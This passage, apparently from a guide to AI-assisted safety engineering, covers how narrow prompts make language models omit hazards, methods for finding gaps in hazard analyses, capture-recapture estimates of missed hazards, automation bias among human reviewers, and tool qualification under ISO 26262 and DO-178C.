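The wording of a prompt can also make an AI model leave things out. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, June 2026) tested this with 64 written descriptions of medical scans. Each included a lung nodule (a small lump) and a life-threatening finding, such as a lung collapsed by trapped air.

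Four models received each description with three different instructions. One asked for all clinically significant findings, another for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strictest for a report on the nodule alone. Two language models then judged whether each answer included the dangerous finding.

When Shin asked for everything, all four models reported the danger almost every time. When he asked for a nodule work-up, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. With the strictest instruction, none ever reported it.

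The result for the strictest instruction isn't surprising, since the models were following it. The nodule work-up matters more because nobody had asked the models to leave anything out. In a later run, the models completed the requested work-up in 91% of cases, so a reviewer who checked only what they included might have found little wrong.

In a test with 24 of the scenarios, a single narrow question about the nodule was enough to cut reporting of the danger from 100% to nearly zero. The average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, the answers got longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the danger 88% of the time, but the two GPT models still never did.

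Stronger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5 left out the danger in every usable answer, although only nine answers to the work-up prompt could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83%, even with the strictest instruction. An engineer who doesn't know how her model behaves can't assume it will mention a hazard unprompted.

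The pattern is more certain than the exact percentages. The judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could have missed a warning near the end. When they read full answers in the later run, the rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini rose to about 20%. The effect was also weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where Shin thinks the hazards stood out more. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with hazard analyses.

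Still, "List the ways this heater could scald someone" is the same kind of request as the nodule work-up. The system description might mention that the owners turn the heater down to 40 °C between visits. A model given the scalding prompt could easily leave this out, even if it would have mentioned the risk of bacteria in answer to a more open question.

Narrow prompts are still useful because they make it easier to get complete entries in a fixed format, so the engineer can keep them and add an open prompt at the end. Shin tested something similar by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original description and GPT-4o mini's report, then asking for any critical finding that the report had left out. Claude found the missing danger in all 24 cases. In another 24 cases with no such danger, it raised three false alarms.

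For the heater, the engineer could start a new conversation, give the second model the system description and the draft, and ask what else could harm anyone. She should include the description because the draft may have left out clues that the model needs.

She shouldn't expect it to find everything, though. Shin's descriptions stated the danger outright, so the model only had to repeat it. In a hazard analysis, the model has to work out that a harmless-sounding fact about the setpoint is dangerous, and sometimes the description won't include that fact.

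Narrow instructions can also cause human reviewers to miss things. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan. Asking a reviewer to check 40 rows sets a similarly narrow task, so a project should separately ask reviewers to look for missing hazards and set aside time for that search.

### Four ways to search

To find what a draft leaves out, the reviewer needs a different starting point or new information, because rereading the draft more carefully is unlikely to reveal much. There are four practical ways to get these. The fresh analysis should come first, before the reviewer has read the draft and been influenced by it.

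In a **fresh analysis**, someone who hasn't seen the draft lists the hazards. This is most useful for finding hazards outside the draft's main theme, such as water that is too cool.

This person should get the drawings and, if possible, see the real heater, because the description in the prompt may also leave things out.

A second method can find what the first leaves out, because each method covers different questions. If an STPA lists only overheating as a hazard, the analyst has no reason to worry about a missing enable signal. In a HAZOP, the analyst applies the guide word "less" to temperature and considers what happens if the water is too cool.

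*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One group of five used a healthcare version of FMEA, and another used SWIFT, which asks "what if" questions about each step. The groups had the same mix of pharmacists, administrators and software developers. The FMEA group found 72 risks in six hours, and the SWIFT group found 61 in two hours.

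Fewer than half of the risks on either the FMEA list or the SWIFT list had even a partial match on the other. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated as most serious, seven had no match in SWIFT and the other five had only a partial one. The two groups consisted of different people, so the methods may explain only part of the difference.

Both groups also missed some of the same things. Earlier investigations and staff interviews had identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a major problem, but both lists largely left it out. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics took blood samples.

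Potts and colleagues blame much of this on the diagram of work steps that both groups used. It covered only what the service directly controlled, so it left out the handovers between organisations. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the process. The subject never reached the final list.

If the STPA control structure leaves out the caretaker, a HAZOP based on the same structure may leave him out too, so a second method works best with a new diagram. The team should also keep a list of everything it sets aside as out of scope and review it before signing.

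**Incident records** can reveal failures that happen regularly but that nobody thought to list, such as the omitted doses in the hospital study. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, found that the centre had not anticipated 13 of 38 incidents in its FMEA.

The reviewer should take each incident and look for a row in the draft that covers it, because starting from the rows only confirms what is already there. She should include near misses, repairs and complaints, and if her system is new, she should look at similar systems elsewhere.

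Incident records contain little information about rare disasters. The hospital study by Shebl and colleagues compared incidents that staff had classed as causing no harm or minor harm. A reviewer who relied on those records alone would have learned about common problems but very little about how a patient might die.

**Interviews with operators and maintainers** are the best way to find out where real use differs from the documents. A caretaker might say that he turns the heater down after every visit. A plumber might know about a pipe to an old laundry room where water stands for months. Neither fact is likely to appear in a manual or an incident report.

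In interviews, it is better to ask people what they do when guests leave, which alarms they ignore, and what they had to fix last winter. Asking "Are there any other hazards?" makes them do the analysis themselves. The interviewer also needs to make it safe to admit to shortcuts, or people may describe only the official procedure.

| Search | Gap it can reveal | Example for the heater | What it can still miss |
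|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh analysis | A hazard outside the draft's main theme | Water that is too cool | Anything both people take for granted |
| Second method | A hazard the first method doesn't ask about | "Less temperature" leads to bacteria | Anything outside a shared diagram |
| Incident records | A failure that happens but isn't on the list | Guests in a similar house fell ill after showering | Rare accidents and problems with new designs |
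| Interviews | A difference between the documents and real use | The caretaker turns the heater down | Things people no longer notice or won't admit |

A small project may not have time to do all four in full. If so, an hour with the caretaker and the repair records is probably more useful than another hour with the draft, because it gives the engineer information the model never had.

### Estimating how many hazards remain

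If two people search separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much they both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then see how many marked ones are in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, there probably aren't many animals they haven't caught.

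Suppose one analyst finds 24 hazards for the heater, another finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The first analyst found 15 of the second one's 20 hazards, or 75%. If she also found 75% of all the hazards, then her 24 are 75% of the total:

Estimated total = 24 × 20 / 15 = 32

Together they know of 24 + 20 − 15 = 29 hazards, so about 3 are missing. A table gives the same answer:

| | Second analyst found it | Second analyst missed it |
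|---|---|---|
| **First analyst found it** | 15 | 9 |
| **First analyst missed it** | 5 | 9 × 5 / 15 = 3 |

A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman is safer with small numbers. It adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end, which gives 25 × 21 / 16 − 1 = 31.8. Unlike the simple formula, it also works when the lists share no items.

Before using either formula, the analysts have to delete false entries and decide which entries describe the same hazard. These decisions can change the result a lot. Potts and colleagues counted partial matches as half a match and estimated that the warfarin service had 190 risks. The two groups had found roughly 110 between them, so both would have missed about 80. With the simple formula, counting only full matches gives about 260 risks, while treating partial matches as full ones gives about 160.

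The formulas also treat all hazards alike. "About 3 missing" could mean three minor nuisances, or it could include the one that kills someone.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the second analyst is no more likely to find a hazard the first analyst found than one the first analyst missed. It also works best when all hazards are about equally easy to find. Neither condition is likely to be met in a hazard analysis.

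Suppose both analysts had read the same draft first, and their lists of 24 and 20 hazards had 19 in common. The estimated total would be 24 × 20 / 19, or about 25. Together they would have listed 25 hazards, so by this estimate nothing would be missing. But they would know of four fewer hazards than the analysts in the first example. The draft made their lists more alike, and more overlap lowers the estimate even when it comes from a shared draft rather than a thorough search.

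Shared blind spots have a similar effect. If both analysts assume that guests use the house all year, they may both miss ten hazards that arise when it is empty. Those ten don't affect any of the counts, so the estimate stays at 32 even though the real total is at least 39.

Some hazards are hard to see even when reviewers don't share assumptions. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated pairs of software inspectors searching for 30 defects. Each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The simple formula typically gave an estimate of about 29 defects when all were easy, 21 when 10 were hard, and 13 when 20 were hard. Both inspectors tended to find the easy defects, so their lists overlapped heavily even though they had missed most of the hard ones.

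The estimate can also be too high. If one analyst looks only at the tank and the other only at the pipes, they might have just two hazards in common. The formula would then give a total of 240, because the analysts divided up the work. Both analysts should search the whole system if they want to use the formula.

Software inspectors have used the method since the early 1990s. Eick and colleagues were the first to apply it to inspections, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). Eick's group didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors generally thought so, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that people are not good at judging this.

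Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using requirements documents with known defects and inspectors who were software professionals at NASA. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the formulas was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best formulas were typically off by 5% to 16%, but few projects can afford four separate hazard analyses.

Two searches can still help analysts make the simpler decision of whether to search again. In simulations by El Emam and Laitenberger, Chapman's version of the formula led to better decisions overall than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice. A rough estimate is often enough. If two analysts know of 29 hazards and the formula gives 60, they should keep looking even if the real number is 50. If it gives 32, they should still check the incident records and talk to the caretaker.

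When a language model serves as the second analyst, the overlap between its list and that of an engineer who has inspected the real heater is probably more informative than the overlap between two models' lists, as long as neither analyst has seen the other's list. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, calculates that two tools that each find 55% of errors will find 80% between them. That is correct if the tools are independent, but if they share blind spots, the combined figure could be much closer to 55%.

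### What no review can find before operation

Briand and colleagues point out that nobody can know the total number of defects in a system before it has been in operation. Even years of operation may not reveal every hazard, since some accidents are very rare.

Some hazards are unknown to everyone at the time of the review. Scientists identified Legionella only after an outbreak at a convention in Philadelphia in 1976. An engineer reviewing a water heater in 1970 couldn't have named it, no matter how many colleagues she asked or what methods and records she used. She might have worried about dirty water in general, but she had no way to know which temperatures were dangerous.

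Other hazards arise only after the review. The owners may start renting the house to a care home, or a plumber may replace the temperature sensor with a model that fails differently. A reviewer can anticipate some changes like these but not all, and she can't test how the heater will behave after 15 years of limescale and repairs.

The team therefore has to keep updating the analysis once the system is running. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, a radiotherapy team linked its incident reports to its FMEA. Staff reporting an incident could choose from a list of failures already in the analysis. Over more than 15 months, the reports helped the team find 16 failures it had overlooked.

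An owner with one water heater doesn't need software for this. The engineer can list the assumptions the analysis depends on, such as "the tank stays at 60 °C" and "the sensor is the original model", and attach the list to the heater. She can also ask the owner and the plumber to call her before they change anything on the list, and to tell her about any illness, leak or repair.

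## Why reviewers stop catching errors, and what helps

The checks for misstatements and gaps only work if the reviewer keeps doing them. When she reaches row 312 of a draft and nearly all the earlier rows were fine, she has good reason to expect this one to be fine too, and checking it properly would take five minutes. When people don't sufficiently check a machine that is usually right, psychologists call it automation complacency. They have studied it for decades, mostly in pilots and doctors, and telling people to be careful doesn't seem to help much.

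### What a reliable aid does to its user

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to follow a moving circle while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and said what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

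The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. On average, the students followed 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. A company could reasonably buy such an aid, but its staff would then make errors they had hardly ever made before.

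Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain this, because the students underrated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still relied on it to monitor for events.

In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. They also found that training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

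Someone who follows wrong advice may not have looked at the other evidence, may have seen it and dismissed it, or may have looked straight at a contradiction without taking it in. They may not know afterwards which of these happened. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in airline-type cockpit simulations were likely to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been there. An engineer who says she compared a row with the data sheet could therefore be sincere but mistaken.

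### Errors that hardly ever turn up

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, apparently because they gave up sooner after finding nothing in most of the pictures.

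A better language model makes fewer errors, so reviewers may be more likely to miss each one that remains. The percentages from the picture searches don't apply to engineering review, because people searched those pictures for seconds, whereas an engineer can reread a row, look something up and return to it the next day.

### Professionals who get wrong advice

Students in a simulator have little at stake, so experiments with qualified people are more informative. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose hospital patients from case descriptions, some with help from an AI model. Stein (2026) summarises the results in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*. Accurate AI advice raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy still fell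 by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

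| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Real products should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which would reduce the total harm but might also make people less suspicious.

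Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

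Doctors who got ChatGPT advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors who got error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. It was probably larger on the three cases with errors, because the advice on the other three was correct. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may be because correct advice raised the second group's scores, rather than because the errors made the first group do worse than they would have alone.

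The harm from wrong AI advice can look small or large depending on the denominator researchers use. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of an AI model. They corrected 477 wrong diagnoses after seeing its advice and were misled into adopting its errors in only 12 cases, or 0.2%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement in only 29.

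These figures are shares of all decisions, so a tool that is rarely wrong will produce a low figure even if people accept every error it makes. For a reviewer, the more useful figure is how often she switches to the tool's answer when it is wrong and hers was right.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with a language model's answer in front of them. The doctors gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%. But the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong in only 48 decisions, and the doctors switched to the wrong answer in about a third of those.

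Doctors may behave differently in their ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which researchers compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier couldn't reliably tell the notes apart, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot. This is encouraging, but the comparison didn't measure whether they noticed its mistakes.

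### When the review takes weeks

The participants in these experiments were students, pilots and medical staff, not safety engineers. Graydon and Lehman's 2025 review found no such studies of people who supervise safety arguments. A reviewer of a hazard analysis may have weeks to work, colleagues to ask and documents to consult, so it is unclear how much these findings apply to her.

Stein, who works on nuclear energy at the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, has looked at this question for nuclear regulators. He thinks slow review has three advantages. Reviewers don't have to decide in seconds, so they have one less reason to rely on a quick impression. Several people check the work in turn, and each can catch what the others missed. Reviewers also have to write down their reasons, which makes them engage with the evidence and gives others something to challenge.

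Each of these advantages can disappear even if the procedure stays the same. Time helps only if the reviewer uses it to think independently. An engineer with three weeks for a review often has two other projects at the same time, and Parasuraman and Manzey associate this kind of competition for attention with complacency. A written justification adds little if the engineer copies it from the model's reasoning.

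Layers of review may also be weaker than they look. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. In an engineering company, the first engineer and the independent reviewer may each rely on the other to check the rows, so the assessor may see two signatures on rows that neither of them checked.

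Stein also lists four risks that slow review adds:

- Habituation: after months of good output, reviewers start to treat the tool's silence as evidence that there is no problem.
- Offloading: a submission may be too long for anyone to take in fully, so there is a strong temptation to let the tool judge whether it is complete.
- Loss of skill: staff who no longer do the routine checks forget how to do them.
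- Diffusion of responsibility: everyone thinks someone else has checked.

He presents these as risks to prepare for, since regulators have barely begun to use such tools and there is little direct evidence. Habituation seems the most likely. Skitka's students became less watchful during a session with just over an hour of flying, so engineers are unlikely to stay fully alert for two years.

Engineers also get less feedback than most of the people in these studies. A radiologist may learn within months that she missed a tumour. If an engineer accepts a wrong row, the heater will probably work for years, just as it would after a careful review. The error shows only when a particular combination of faults occurs, which may never happen.

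Stein describes the US Patriot missile system in Iraq in 2003 as an example of how an organisation can lose its checks. In two incidents, operators fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. According to a later analysis, the causes were unwarranted trust in the system's classifications and training that had put too little emphasis on verifying them. The operators had far less time to decide than a safety engineer has, but the training and culture had developed over years.

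These findings probably carry over to engineers in direction more than in size. A reviewer with time and documents should do better than a radiologist who clicks through 50 images, but there is no good reason to assume that the reviewer is immune to the same effects.

### Fewer errors, found less often

Suppose a tool writes 400 entries for a hazard analysis and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 20 errors. The reviewer's detection rate is 80%, so she finds 16 and leaves 4. The company then buys a better tool that gets only 1% wrong. The reviewer relaxes, and her detection rate falls to 40%. The new draft has 4 errors, of which she finds 1.6 on average and leaves 2.4. The calculation is:

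Errors left = entries × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

These figures are invented, but they show how the finished analysis can have fewer errors even when the reviewer's detection rate falls by half. If she signed the new draft without reading it, 4 errors would remain, the same number as after her careful review of the old one.

The number of dangerous errors may still rise, because the remaining errors may not be of the same kind as before. Suppose 2 of the original 20 errors could kill someone, and the better tool repeats both because they depend on something nobody told it. An average of 0.4 dangerous errors would remain with the old tool and the careful reviewer, compared with 1.2 with the new tool and the relaxed reviewer. The number of dangerous errors would triple even though the total fell by 40%.

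The error rate also doesn't count gaps, because a missing hazard isn't one of the 400 entries. If both drafts leave out five hazards, the careful reviewer might find three of them and the relaxed reviewer only one. The old arrangement would then leave a total of 6 misstatements and gaps, and the new one 6.4.

Another problem appears when the work changes. A tool that performs well on ordinary water heaters may do much worse on a new design that combines a heat pump with solar panels. If its error rate goes back up to 5% while the reviewer keeps the habits she formed on the easy drafts, 12 errors will remain:

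| Situation | Errors in the draft | Detection rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool, careful reviewer | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Better tool, relaxed reviewer | 4 | 40% | 2.4 |
| Better tool on an unfamiliar system, relaxed reviewer | 20 | 40% | 12 |

A manager who wants to relax the review because the tool has improved should therefore find out how often it makes dangerous errors or leaves gaps, and how well it handles the type of system in question. Its average error rate on past projects isn't enough information for that decision.

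### Warnings and training

A notice that the tool can make mistakes is easy to add but probably achieves very little. Skitka's students knew that the aid could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course, yet both groups still missed errors.

Training aimed at automation bias may do more. People whom Skitka and colleagues trained to recognise it made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. This makes sense, because being suspicious of the rows in front of her doesn't show an engineer which rows are missing. Training therefore doesn't replace a separate search for gaps.

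Stein reports that aviation training works better when trainees experience deliberate automation failures than when they only hear about them. An engineering team could do something similar by giving new reviewers a real draft that contained a serious mistake. The reviewers would check it as if it were live work and find out afterwards what they had accepted.

Warnings about particular entries look more promising than general ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a recent randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again put serious errors into half of the recommendations. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different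 families produced the scores. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The doctors got the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which helped. A traffic light would also be riskier in a hazard analysis. Models can share blind spots, so a wrong row can get a green light, and that might make the engineer less careful than no light at all. The light also can't turn red for a missing row. It is safer to use the lights to decide which rows to read first, and to check every row that involves serious harm whatever its colour.

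### Explanations

In Jabbour and colleagues' study, explanations did little to help reviewers see where the tool went wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result for language models. Biased answers greatly reduced the benefit doctors got from the model, and having it write out more reasoning didn't fix this.

Some explanations work better than others, though. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists advice from language models in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

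One possible reason is that a reader can check a chain of steps and find the broken one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether language models trust other software too much, summarises similar findings from earlier research on people. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone.

A team that wants explanations from its tool should ask for ones with numbers and named parts, because an engineer can check them. For example, the explanation for a row about the water heater might be "The sensor reads 35 °C too low, so it shows 60 °C when the water is at 95 °C, and the controller keeps heating." The engineer can check that with a subtraction. If the explanation were "Sensor faults of this kind are well known in domestic systems and normally have limited consequences," she could only believe it or not.

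Even an explanation like this doesn't make the entry more likely to be right, as Wu and colleagues' risk ratings showed.

### Links to sources

Linking each entry to a source seems like an improvement, and Stein recommends it. But in their experiment with skin conditions, Chanda and colleagues found that it also has an unexpected danger.

Each doctor answered 16 questions. They saw the model's answer and the passages it cited, and had to judge whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. They could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved.

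The results were very different when the doctor was right and the model was wrong. If the doctor thought none of the passages supported the model, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. If they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. None of those passages could have established the wrong answer. They may have covered the right disease or drug without containing the fact that mattered.

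The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors may have found the citations convincing in cases where they were already unsure. But these doctors decided before they saw the model's answer and had to rate every source, which is more than most real reviewers do.

Links to sources are still useful, because a reviewer can't open a source that the tool didn't name. But she may see a link and assume the source supports the claim without reading it. An engineer who confirmed only that the heater's sensor had a data sheet would have accepted the row with the unsupported 35 °C error.

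A simple rule is to have the reviewer copy out the sentence that proves the claim. If she can't find one, she should label the entry an assumption. This would take too long for a table of 400 rows, so she could do it only for entries where an error could seriously hurt someone and for any number that another calculation depends on.

### Limits on volume and protected time

Reviewers accept more of an AI system's output when it is harder to check or correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer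 to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Many teams using review software will want a reason for every entry the engineer rejects, because the reasons are useful later. But if rejecting an entry means writing a paragraph and accepting it takes one click, she has an incentive to accept. It would be better to ask for a one-line reason in both cases, at least for the serious hazards.

The other way to reduce the reviewer's effort is to give her less to read. A model that writes 183 unsafe control actions may not have found more distinct ones than a model that writes 45, because some entries may repeat others. The engineer can merge duplicates before the review starts and send back a draft that is mostly filler.

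None of these studies gives a safe number of entries per day, so a team has to set its own limit. At five minutes each, 400 entries take about 33 hours. A reviewer who can concentrate on this for three hours a day needs about eleven working days. If her manager has promised the result by Friday, he has in effect decided that most entries will go unchecked. They should agree on the hours before the tool produces the draft, because any estimate made afterward will look excessive next to the time the tool took.

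More time alone won't solve the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the medical experts abandoned correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, although the pressure made their errors larger. The doctors in the 2025 trial had more than 12 minutes per case and were still misled by wrong advice. Reviewers need protected time to check the sources and the mechanism of each entry, but someone still has to make sure they use it for that. Keeping those hours free of other work may matter as much as how many there are.

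### Personal responsibility

Some of these problems arise because no one person is responsible for a given row. Stein recommends naming the person who answers for each judgement. He cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while complying with a procedure alone didn't offer the same protection.

A company can't easily make reviewers feel accountable. When Mosier and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would be accountable, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But they may have felt accountable because they were already careful people.

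Adding a signature box is therefore unlikely to help much. Dividing the draft between two reviewers may be more useful, because each would know that nobody else was going to check her part. For example, one engineer could be responsible for the mechanisms and the other for the severity ratings, and both could also search for gaps on their own.

The reviewer also has to be able to disagree with the tool without being penalized. If her manager complains when she holds up a delivery by rejecting 30 rows, she will probably reject fewer next time. Stein suggests having reviewers record their doubts and any disagreements with the tool, which makes disagreement a normal part of the work. He also recommends testing reviewers with planted errors and tracking how often they change the tool's entries.

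### Working without the tool

Skills can fade when people stop using them, perhaps within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

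This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It also concerns a visual skill that doctors use many times a week. A safety engineer may do only a few hazard analyses a year. She could forget more slowly than the doctors, or lose most of her practice as soon as a tool takes over two or three of those analyses.

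Stein recommends doing selected reviews without AI, on a fixed schedule. There doesn't seem to be good evidence yet on whether this works or how often it is needed. It is still a sensible precaution, because an engineer who can no longer analyse a heater from scratch will have trouble judging someone else's analysis.

The exercise should include the work that the tool normally does. If the tool usually suggests causes, the engineer should work out the causes of a few serious hazards herself, using the drawings and repair records. A team could do this for one subsystem in each project, so that the result goes into the real analysis and people don't skip the exercise when they are busy.

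Junior engineers most need practice at writing analyses themselves. An experienced reviewer who relies on the tool for two years may lose some skill, but someone who joins the team after the tool arrives may never learn to do the work, and in ten years could be the expert who reviews the tool's drafts. A junior engineer should write several complete analyses, with an experienced colleague to criticise them, before signing one that a model wrote.

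## Showing that a review can be relied on

A company that wants to use a language model on a product that must meet a safety standard needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch, because the main standards let a project skip tool qualification if people reliably check the tool's output. A company can protect its reviewers' time and keep their skills fresh without finding this out.

### How ISO 26262 classifies a tool

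Part 8 of the automotive standard ISO 26262 requires the project to classify each use of a tool in two ways, which Iskande summarises in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, a blog post for the chip maker Analog Devices.

Tool impact (TI) is about whether a malfunction of the tool could put an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle, or fail to detect one that is already there:

- TI1: The project can argue that this is impossible.
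- TI2: All other cases.

Tool error detection (TD) is about how confident the project is that it would prevent the malfunction or notice the wrong output:

- TD1: High confidence.
- TD2: Medium confidence.
- TD3: All other cases.

The two classes together give a tool confidence level (TCL), as in Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
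| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 tools do. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains that TCL1 means the project requires the lowest level of confidence in the tool. If other checks would catch the tool's errors, the project doesn't need much confidence in the tool itself. The names are easy to misread, and a Siemens blog post describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence.

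A tool that drafts hazard analyses belongs in TI2, because it can leave out a hazard such as freezing. Whether it needs qualification therefore depends only on error detection. According to Semiconductor Engineering, a project needs strong arguments and evidence to claim TD1. Labour-intensive reviews of the tool's results or a second, redundant tool could provide them.

Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, describe how to do the classification in practice. For each use of a tool, the team lists what could go wrong, looks for a measure that would catch it, and estimates the detection class. One way to find the possible failures is to apply guide words to the tool's output, as in a HAZOP. For the holiday house's draft, this might give:

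| Guide word | Failure of the tool | Measure | Plausible class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many | Repeated rows bury the serious ones | The engineer merges duplicates | TD1 |
| Wrong | A row has the sensor error backwards | The engineer traces every mechanism | TD1 or TD2, depending on how well she does it |
| Too few | No row mentions freezing | The engineer searches for gaps | TD3, unless she can show that her searches work |

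A cautious project would classify the tool by the failure the engineer's review is least likely to catch. Here that failure is a missing row, so the tool would be TCL3 and need qualification, even if the engineer were excellent at correcting rows.

Qualifying a language model is difficult, though. Iskande lists four methods, and each has a problem:

- **Evidence from earlier use** only counts if the tool did the same job under similar conditions, and the provider may have changed the model since.
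- **Evaluation of the development process** requires access to the provider's records, which a customer may not get.
- **Validation** requires test cases with known answers, and for hazard analyses experts disagree about the answers.
- **Development to a safety standard** is something the provider of a general-purpose model is unlikely to have done.

Most projects will therefore be tempted to promise a thorough review and claim TD1.

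### Aviation software

DO-178C is the standard for software on aircraft, and its companion DO-330 covers tool qualification. The US aviation regulator accepts them as one way to comply with its rules. Under these documents, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output.

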